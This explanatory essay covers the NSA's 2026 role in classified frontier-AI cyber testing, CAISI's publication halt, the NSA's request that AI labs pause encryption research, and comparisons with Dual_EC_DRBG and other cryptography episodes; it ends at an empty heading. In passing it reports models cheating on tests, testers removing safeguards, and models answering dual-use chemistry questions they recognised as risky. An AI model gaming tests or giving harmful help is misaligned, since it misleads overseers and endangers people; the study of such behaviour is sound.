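In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company did not release it to the public, but shared it with about 150 organisations so they could start repairing the flaws. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and CAISI had access by late April, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, did not.

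In April the White House removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Chris Fall replaced him. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards the company, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

In May the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported, so it had access to models from five major developers. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the new agreements allow for classified testing, and developers supply versions with weakened safeguards. Testers need these versions to measure what a model can do, because the normal version may refuse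 to help with an attack. Later that month the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements without explanation.

These agreements could have made CAISI the centre of all government testing, including classified tests. But The Washington Post reported in May that the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test the models. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) found signs in the White House's plans that it preferred the intelligence agencies.

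### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject in May, but postponed it a few hours before the ceremony. He said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about losing ground to China. People who had seen the draft described it to reporters, and CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* gives the main provisions. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The two versions differ as follows:

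| | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government's early access | 90 days before public release | up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Classified tests of cyber capabilities | the NSA conducts them | the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop them |
| Deciding which models to cover | several agencies take part, including NIST | the NSA's director decides, and need not consult NIST |
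| Developers' participation | voluntary | voluntary |

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, called the cut from 90 days in the draft order to 30 in the final one a "game changer" because it would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The two periods also end at different points. The final order's 30 days end when selected banks and security firms get the model, and a company may give it to them weeks before releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The government may therefore still see a model well before the public does.

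Section 3 of the order puts three officials in charge of the testing arrangements: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through CISA's director. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary acting through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

The three officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of what a model can do in cyberattacks and cyber defence. They also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order then states, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". This careless wording could mean that the director sets the threshold or that the director decides which models have passed it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* takes it to mean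 the decisions about individual models, which is the more natural reading of a rule about designating models. In either case, the NSA makes the most important decision. The director must consult the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser and CISA, but NIST is not on this second list.

This is the reverse of the legal arrangement for encryption, in which NIST writes the standards and must consult the NSA. NIST could have rejected Dual_EC_DRBG, but it has no authority to reject the choice of covered models.

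Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. If it is, they can give the government early access and help to choose the trusted partners. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, wrote that developers can decline to take part in the program but can't refuse the designation: "You can't decline the label." Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quoted him and pointed out that the government will share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn its result. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model without the developer's help, so a developer could delay the designation until release by not cooperating.

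The order attaches no penalty to the designation. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3, but not their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves.

The Congressional Research Service noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model, provides no new money, and does not make clear which organisations should do the technical work on the benchmark. It added that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days could be too short to find a serious danger.

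Three days after the order, Trump signed a related directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directed the defence and intelligence agencies to work with AI companies and make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". So within one week the NSA received a leading role in deciding which models were dangerous and instructions to acquire the most advanced ones for its own use.

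### The halt on publication

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report, which identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing the results inside the government.

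The Journal's sources also said some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and described Trump's AI policy as "a whole-of-government effort".

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He accepted the NSA's involvement, praising its "world-class cybersecurity expertise", and wanted it to work with CAISI. He read the sentence about the NSA's director in yet another way, as giving the director power to decide when to share assessments with developers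 and researchers. His reading differed from a defence reporter's, so the order should have been clearer about what the director decides.

CAISI never published the great majority of its model evaluations, so the halt stopped only a small stream of reports. When the centre announced its agreements in May, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes only about half a dozen assessments of particular models, and three of those came out after the halt. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) wrongly reported that the centre had "already published more than 40 model evaluations" and that these served as a shared public baseline. Most of CAISI's testing had been secret long before the NSA got its new role.

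### Publication since July

CAISI soon started publishing again. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download and run it. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and about as capable as an American model released six months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

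A week later CAISI and the British institute published a joint report on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They tested it on ExploitBench, a public benchmark based on 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model fully succeeds if it turns a flaw into an attack that lets it run any program on the victim's computer. Kimi K3 never did this, while the most capable models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these figures and notes that the testers had turned off the American models' safeguards.

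CAISI later assessed GLM-5.3, from the same company as GLM-5.2. Since the halt, every assessment of a particular model that NIST has listed has been of a Chinese one, with American models included only for comparison. A foreign bank choosing between suppliers can therefore read the US government's criticisms only of the Chinese models. CAISI had also published mostly about Chinese models before the halt, but its list includes a joint test with the British institute from the Biden years, when the two tested models before release.

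The rest of NIST's AI work is still fairly open, and much of it concerns testing methods rather than results. NIST has published papers on the statistics of AI evaluations and on monitoring models after release, as well as practices for handling incidents during training and testing. CAISI runs a research blog, where it has described models cheating on tests. It also has an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate the AI products the agency buys. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes CAISI's launch of a project on standards for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. NIST also runs a consortium of outside organisations with six working groups on subjects such as measurement, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

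Outsiders can therefore still comment on NIST's methods, as they can on a draft encryption standard, but they cannot know whether the NSA's benchmark follows any of those methods.

### The August framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework, a voluntary arrangement with developers. An official said they had finished it, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

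The White House told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models. A 30-day preview does relatively little to control such a model, since nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. But defenders could use the time to repair flaws before attackers got the model, and the exclusion exempts a large class of models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Cairncross wanted American open models to spread around the world. Testing them first might have slowed their spread.

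In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies because they had read the rules and most open-source developers had not. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for details. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the British institute, which tests many of the same models.

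The programme's progress is also unclear. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. He did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had handed over an unreleased model. Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean several things. The NSA might use a model through a service the company controls, run a version inside a government system, or get access to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba was referring at least partly to using the models, since he also promised that staff would check that their use of AI complied with surveillance law.

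### The case for the NSA and for secrecy

The administration has said little in public about why it chose the NSA, but there are good reasons for the choice. The agency has far more experience than CAISI of breaking into computers, and it can tell whether an attack that works in a test would also work against a real, defended network. The joint report on Kimi K3 states that its simulated network had no active defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker. The NSA also protects classified networks, which civilian testers can't easily replicate.

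Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to such models. But he thought the Commerce Department should have a role too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). A former official told CyberScoop that earlier government tests had needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, and that the government now felt ready to test models on its own.

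The NSA was already involved under Biden, whose memorandum asked it to develop classified cyber tests. Britain appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, as interim director of its institute, which critics of CAISI often hold up as a model. The American arrangement is unusual because the intelligence agency decides which models are covered.

There is also a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are public, so a developer could train a model on them. The NSA could build tests around flaws that nobody outside the agency knows about. Publishing those tests would let developers train on them and might also teach attackers how to use the flaws.

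The argument is weaker for test results. An attacker can learn from a score which model is worth stealing or misusing, but not how to carry out an attack. And if the administration thinks such information is too dangerous to publish, it is odd that CAISI has resumed publishing with Chinese open-weight models. The GLM-5.2 report states that a model anyone can download will help to develop attacks. Publishing this is defensible because businesses need the warning, but those that use American models need warnings too. There is even less reason to classify the whole framework. Officials could keep the threshold secret and still publish how a company applies, who sees its model and how it can dispute a mistake.

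The New York Times reported in August that the NSA was also using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The two uses reflect the agency's dual mission. A model that is good at finding flaws endangers American networks but is also useful to the agency that assesses the danger. The NSA might therefore designate a model partly to get it early, or play down a danger to keep a useful tool available. No public evidence suggests that it has done either, but because the benchmark is secret, there would probably be none if it had.

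### Voluntary testing or a licence

Some critics think that the government now decides when companies may release frontier models, whatever the order says about licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes this case from the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, reaches much the same conclusion. They rely mainly on what happened in the weeks after Trump signed the order:

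- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The controls barred foreigners from using them, and the public lost access altogether.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said that it did not want this to become "the long-term default", as Stratfor reported. On the same day Anthropic said that Commerce had cleared it to give Mythos 5 to a small number of approved organisations.
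- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together had the effect of a licence, although no single step created one. OpenAI had just seen what happened to its rival, so it could hardly treat the government's request as optional. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to unpublished rules, which would let a president delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give a political ally early access as a "trusted partner".

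The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* instead treats section 3(c) of the order as a real refusal to create a licensing agency, but notes that the benchmark would give a future mandatory system the measurements it needed. That is a fair reading of the text, but Commerce didn't need section 3 to stop Anthropic, because it already had its export control powers.

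The events of June and July show that the government can hold back a model. They are weaker evidence of a regular licensing system, and weaker still of one run by the NSA. Transformer said the decision to block Mythos and Fable resulted from a struggle for influence among Trump's advisers and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but the test had little effect on the decision. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, which suggests the agency was not in control. The government had lifted those restrictions by late August. No covered frontier model had been publicly named by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the NSA's director had ever used the new power.

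A company might prefer a formal licence because it would know what to submit, how long the decision should take and where to appeal. Under the present arrangement it can legally refuse a request, but it has to guess what will happen if it does. By December the NSA was also making requests about encryption research, which *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared to "a secret regulatory regime".

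## The NSA's request to pause AI research on encryption, 2026

The NSA had tried to restrain outside research on encryption once before. In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing the kind of work that only governments had done until then, and the agency spent several years looking for a way to control it.

### Academic papers and the NSA, 1977–1989

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society whose journal had published Diffie and Hellman's work on public-key encryption. He warned that US arms export rules covered cryptography, so authors might break the law if they published papers or sent them abroad without a licence. Meyer wrote as an ordinary member of the society, but journalists soon discovered that he worked for the NSA.

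Hellman and two of his students were due to present papers at one of the society's meetings that October. Stanford's lawyers were willing to defend Hellman but less sure that they could protect the students, so he presented their papers himself. The government prosecuted no one. The Senate committee that investigated DES also looked into the letter and concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

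The government had stronger powers over patents. A 1951 law lets it order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, with a penalty of up to two years in prison for disobeying. In 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle who had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Both complained to the press, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

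Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since 1977, argued in a January 1979 speech that unrestricted publication could damage the agency's ability to read foreign communications, and he asked academics to discuss the problem. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which in 1981 recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could then ask them to change or withhold something. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member advisory committee, and the NSA's director would choose two of its members. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's decision. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented because he thought even a voluntary system would hold back research that the public needed.

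Some researchers sent in their papers, but the system gradually lost its purpose. The NSA could not make anyone take part. Cryptography was also becoming an international subject with regular conferences in Europe, and European researchers had no reason to ask an American agency for comments. In 1987 the US government put a secrecy order on an invention that Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had already described in public, but it soon cancelled the order. Two years later the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers, but the activist John Gilmore got a copy and posted it on the internet.

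### Faster progress than expected

In 2026 AI companies at first published their encryption results much as academics do. On 28 July Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had defeated test versions of HAWK, a signature scheme NIST was considering as a standard. The model had also improved the best known attack on a shortened form of AES, with seven rounds instead of ten. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) pointed out that neither result affected any system in use. The AES attack would need about 4 × 10³¹ chosen messages, far more data than all the world's computers can store.

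Other work stayed private. VandeHei reported on 6 December that Anthropic, OpenAI and "to a lesser extent" Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies and the administration had been discussing this since the summer. By his account, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could if they used enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

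### Who paused, and when

Also on 6 December, Reuters gave the most detailed account, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, but VandeHei wrote that it was "unclear if all did".

| Company | Reported start of the pause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2026 | one of Reuters' two sources |
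| Google | November 2026 | Reuters' two sources |
| OpenAI | by 30 November 2026 | a report that day in The Information, a technology news site |

Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, gave similar months for the pauses but also wrote that the order to stop had come "last week", at the start of December. These can't both be right if the companies paused because the NSA asked them to. October and November are more likely, because Wheatley was retelling the Reuters story, which doesn't give the later date.

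It is also unclear what the companies stopped doing. Anthropic showed new results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, when it had supposedly been in a "holding pattern" for weeks. It may have obtained those results before the pause, or the pause may have covered only encryption already in use. Google and Anthropic did not answer Reuters' questions. OpenAI referred Reuters to a joint statement with Anthropic that doesn't mention a pause.

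### The published results on lattices

The results of 30 November concerned lattices, which are grids of points. ML-KEM, the method NIST had chosen for agreeing on keys, uses lattices with a repeating structure. This structure makes ML-KEM faster and its keys smaller, but cryptographers have long worried that it might also help an attacker. An Anthropic model found a way to use the structure to attack some problems involving such lattices with a quantum computer.

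This method matters mainly because of how its cost grows. With most earlier attacks, the work rises exponentially as the lattice gets bigger. With the new one it rises more slowly, at a rate that mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. But an attack can grow more slowly and still be useless at the sizes people use. The following figures are made up to show how this happens. The old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps for a lattice of size *n*, and the new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³):

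| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁷²⁹ |
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²¹⁹⁷ |
| 16,384 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁴⁴ |

In this example, the new attack outperforms the old one only for lattices much bigger than anyone needs, and at that size neither is feasible. The real attack is similar. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, examined the results before publication. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs "vastly more computation" against NIST's standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It also needs a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better attack that runs on ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthened the case for lattices without the repeating structure.

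The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but could not tell whether the improvements would ever threaten ML-KEM in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, use the largest version they could manage, and combine methods that are based on different mathematics.

### The unpublished findings

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had disclosed other "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But the same day the NSA told the operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. In its guidance, the NSA also told them to find and remove several methods that the government had not approved, including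 some that many websites use.

The two messages can both be true. Replacing encryption takes years, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit this year may therefore still endanger data that must stay secret for ten years. But together the messages alarmed readers who had no details, and bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

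OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They also said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They did not name the affected algorithms, and declined to publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

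Others have tried to guess what the discovery was. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said that his company had been briefed, and he advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Soghoian (2026) collected several more clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance singled out that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that P-256 was "broken", though cryptographers use that word even for impractical attacks.

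P-256 is one of the curves that the NSA generated for NIST from seeds it never explained, and the most common version of Dual_EC_DRBG uses it. If the weakness affects only P-256, people will ask whether the NSA chose the curve because of it. A weakness in all curves of that size would not raise that suspicion, since it would also affect Bernstein's Curve25519. No public evidence favours either possibility. Soghoian says a key question is whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Only people with access to classified information can answer that.

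### What NIST and CAISI did

NIST sets the civilian standards in question but was not one of the three bodies behind the government's joint statement. Late on 3 December it posted its own statement, which said that it had "assessed the recent research results reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). It urged organisations to adopt those standards faster, and said that it would soon publish a timetable for retiring the older methods sooner.

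Soghoian noticed that the assessment seems to cover only the published lattice papers. NIST did not say whether it had examined, or even seen, the private findings. It also named none of the older algorithms, so a bank could not tell which of its systems to replace first.

The timing suggests that NIST's cryptographers may have learned about the private findings late. On 21 October NIST approved *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to move to the new standards. Six weeks later NIST was promising a faster timetable. By then the AI companies had been talking to the government for months, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, was one of the two bodies they had told about the findings. CAISI may not have been free to tell NIST's cryptographers, or the cryptographers may have known but been unable to put the information in a public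 document.

Less is known about CAISI's part. VandeHei says CAISI received the companies' reports, but neither he nor Reuters describes it testing the findings, advising on the pause or helping to write the NSA's proposals. The NSA seems to have made the decisions on encryption, though the two agencies do work together publicly. In October they issued joint advice on preparing for incidents involving AI, according to NSA (2026).

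Outsiders could check only some of the government's and companies' assurances. Anthropic published the lattice papers, so any specialist can test NIST's claim that its standards survive them. The review panel had two weeks with the results and independently reached the same conclusion. Only the small group who have seen the private findings can test the claim that they pose no immediate threat. British cybersecurity officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and agreed that there was "no immediate threat". Their confirmation is useful, but their agency is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner. The companies' assurance that the new standards are unaffected also depends on the word of people who can't show their evidence. Soghoian understands that outside experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret.

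### The rules the NSA was considering

Nobody described the pause as permanent. Reuters' two sources said the NSA was also weighing rules for future work and had shown them to the companies. Under these rules, researchers in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive work on encryption, companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms, and the NSA would see any significant discovery first.

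Reuters could not find out whether these would be legal requirements, who would enforce them or how many companies they would cover. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to do part of what the NSA wanted. In their joint statement, they said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

The security clearances would change the field most. The government normally requires them for people who work on its own secrets and has rarely required them for theoretical science. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

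The NSA replied in a statement on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It said it was helping the companies to defend themselves against foreign intelligence services, which were targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The companies could then, it said, develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

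This is not really a denial, because an agency could ask for a pause on one sensitive subject and still believe that it was not slowing technology in general. DiMolfetta noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (2026) that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on encryption. Several news organisations had reported the request, so a flat denial would have been the obvious reply if the reports were wrong.

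### Time for repairs

The best argument for the NSA's request is that defenders need time. A bank might have to replace encryption in its phone app, its cash machines and a payment system last updated in 2009. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which know exactly what is wrong and have plenty of engineers, expect to need until mid-2027 to finish upgrading their own systems. If someone published a practical attack tomorrow, most organisations would have no defence ready.

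Research results can also be stolen. The companies look after their own security, and a foreign intelligence service that broke into one could take a finished attack without having to discover it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast on 6 December that research into code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees what. VandeHei also thought the government and the companies had handled the problem well. Altman's support counts for less because OpenAI had delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request in June and has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

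But keeping a known attack secret is different from not looking for new ones. Security researchers routinely withhold the details of a flaw until people have time to fix it, and few of the NSA's critics object to that. A pause on research also stops companies from finding out which of the remaining methods are safe. Anthropic's lattice papers gave people better reasons to trust some methods and new reasons to watch others, and users about to replace all their encryption badly need that information. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts believed controls would harm national security.

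How much time a pause gains depends on how far behind other countries are. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones, and Anthropic had by then lost nearly two months of research. The 90-day figure is a rough one for models in general, and a laboratory with an equally good model might still miss a particular discovery. But if it is anywhere near right, Chinese researchers could have the same results months before even OpenAI and Anthropic have finished their upgrades. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The NSA's earlier voluntary reviews support his point, since they could not cover foreign researchers. But the agency now has an advantage it lacked in 1981, when anyone with a pencil could work on ciphers. Only a few companies have the most powerful AI models, and the agency can put its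 request to all the American ones within a week.

### An agency with a use for the weaknesses

The proposed first look creates a conflict of interest. If an AI company found a flaw in the encryption used by a bank in Frankfurt, the NSA would learn about it before the bank did, and perhaps before NIST. The agency could warn people or use the flaw to read their messages. Wheatley reported that Soghoian told Reuters outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the NSA. Soghoian also thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws favors secrecy.

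The NSA's behaviour in December counts partly in its favour. If it had wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use, it would hardly have urged people to abandon the affected encryption, and VandeHei reported that it issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. But the weaknesses could still be useful to the agency after the warning. Upgrading doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded, and the NSA presumably has recordings of its own. It could also have used the weaknesses against foreign users until they upgraded.

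A first look for the NSA would be easier to accept if someone outside the agency received the same information at the same time and could insist on a warning. NIST would be an obvious choice, and Soghoian argues that it should speak for the government on encryption instead of the NSA. Reuters did not report that the proposals gave NIST this role or gave companies a way to appeal. In 1981, academics could appeal to an advisory committee, and they could publish even if it sided with the NSA.

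## What the cryptographic record shows about AI testing, and what it does not

Few published works compare the NSA's role in AI testing with its role in encryption standards. Kostyuk and Landau published their study of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2022, before the government had an AI testing centre. Hickok (2026) argues in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that "very few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems", but contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety rules and doesn't mention Dual_EC_DRBG.

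One suggestion in online discussions that make this comparison is that international groups should write the AI test criteria, because NIST could rig them to spare something dangerous that the NSA was doing with AI. That might not prevent rigging, since ISO, an international group, adopted Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST did.

### The cases side by side

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who had the expertise | What was secret | What the NSA stood to gain | Who could check | How the truth came out |
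|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES S-boxes, 1977 | IBM and the NSA | the design rules and the attack behind them | a longer lead over foreign cryptographers | anyone had the tables, but few knew the attack | academics published the attack around 1990, and IBM published the rules after 17 years |
| DES key length, 1977 | IBM and the NSA | the NSA's request for 48 bits | a cipher that only very rich attackers could break | anyone who could do the arithmetic | the NSA began to release its own history after 31 years |
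| DSA, 1991 | the NSA | who designed it, and why | a signature standard that could not encrypt | anyone could study the algorithm | a lawsuit, within about two years |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | the NSA | the cipher | less encryption that the government could not read | five reviewers, for a few weeks | an outsider found an escrow flaw after one year, and the government released the cipher after five |
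| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 | the NSA | how it made the points | very probably a way to read other people's traffic | anyone could show that a backdoor was possible | two Microsoft researchers gave a warning after one year, and leaked documents followed after seven |
| Simon and Speck, 2013 | the NSA | which attacks it knew about | ciphers that its suppliers would use | anyone could attack the ciphers | it has not |
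| AI benchmark, 2026 | the NSA and the AI companies | the tests, the threshold and the framework | early access to models that find flaws | officials with clearances | it has not |

How long each secret lasted depended mostly on what outsiders had to work with. Matt Blaze found the flaw in Clipper's escrow system within a year because he could experiment with it. Academics had the S-boxes from the start but took 15 years to discover the attack that the S-boxes resisted. Mathematical analysis could not have revealed that the NSA had asked for a 48-bit key, because the request was recorded only in files and people's memories.

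Outsiders have no comparable information about the AI benchmark. Hickok adds that they won't get the criteria or the results through freedom of information requests, which is how many of the facts about Dual_EC_DRBG came out. They will have to rely on leaks, declassification and what the AI companies choose to say. Officials do leak news of their disputes, and The Wall Street Journal learned within a week of the order that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing. Technical details usually take much longer to come out. If the benchmark's details stay secret for as long as those of Dual_EC_DRBG did, the public won't learn until 2033 whether the threshold the NSA set in 2026 was sensible.

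### Where the comparison holds

NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual_EC_DRBG. CAISI has more experts than that, but it has been losing people. An Associated Press report from November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says that Chris Fall resigned as director after a few months and that NIST's own director was filling in. It puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. (Transformer's figure of $15 million includes the loan from the technology fund.)

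The centre can draw on outside expertise for some subjects. In October it and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about dual-use procedures, which a chemist could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they identified a question as dual-use.

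Many chemists work at universities and companies, so the government could find other partners if it stopped trusting Scale. The NSA would be harder to replace. Plenty of private firms test computer networks for weaknesses, but very few people outside intelligence agencies have broken into a foreign government's defended networks. CAISI therefore depends on the NSA for judgements about advanced hacking, much as NIST once depended on it for judgements about elliptic curves.

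The NSA also still has a use for unrepaired software flaws. AI models have made this conflict of interest larger because one model can find thousands of these flaws. Section 2 of the White House order told the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the NSA and others, to set up a clearinghouse to check flaws and coordinate repairs. This should get many flaws fixed. But the order doesn't forbid the NSA from using what it learns there before repairs are ready, or mention the government's existing process for deciding which flaws to disclose.

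Foreign users can abandon American AI models more easily than they could abandon American encryption standards. A bank in Frankfurt has to use the same cipher as the banks it exchanges messages with, which is one reason NIST's standards survived the scandal. If it distrusts American testing of AI, it can switch to a Chinese or European model without waiting for other banks to do the same. The only drawback is that the model may be worse. CAISI itself estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight model was about six months behind. Many companies might accept that, particularly after the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June. Hickok expects such decisions to encourage other countries to diversify.

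### Where it breaks down

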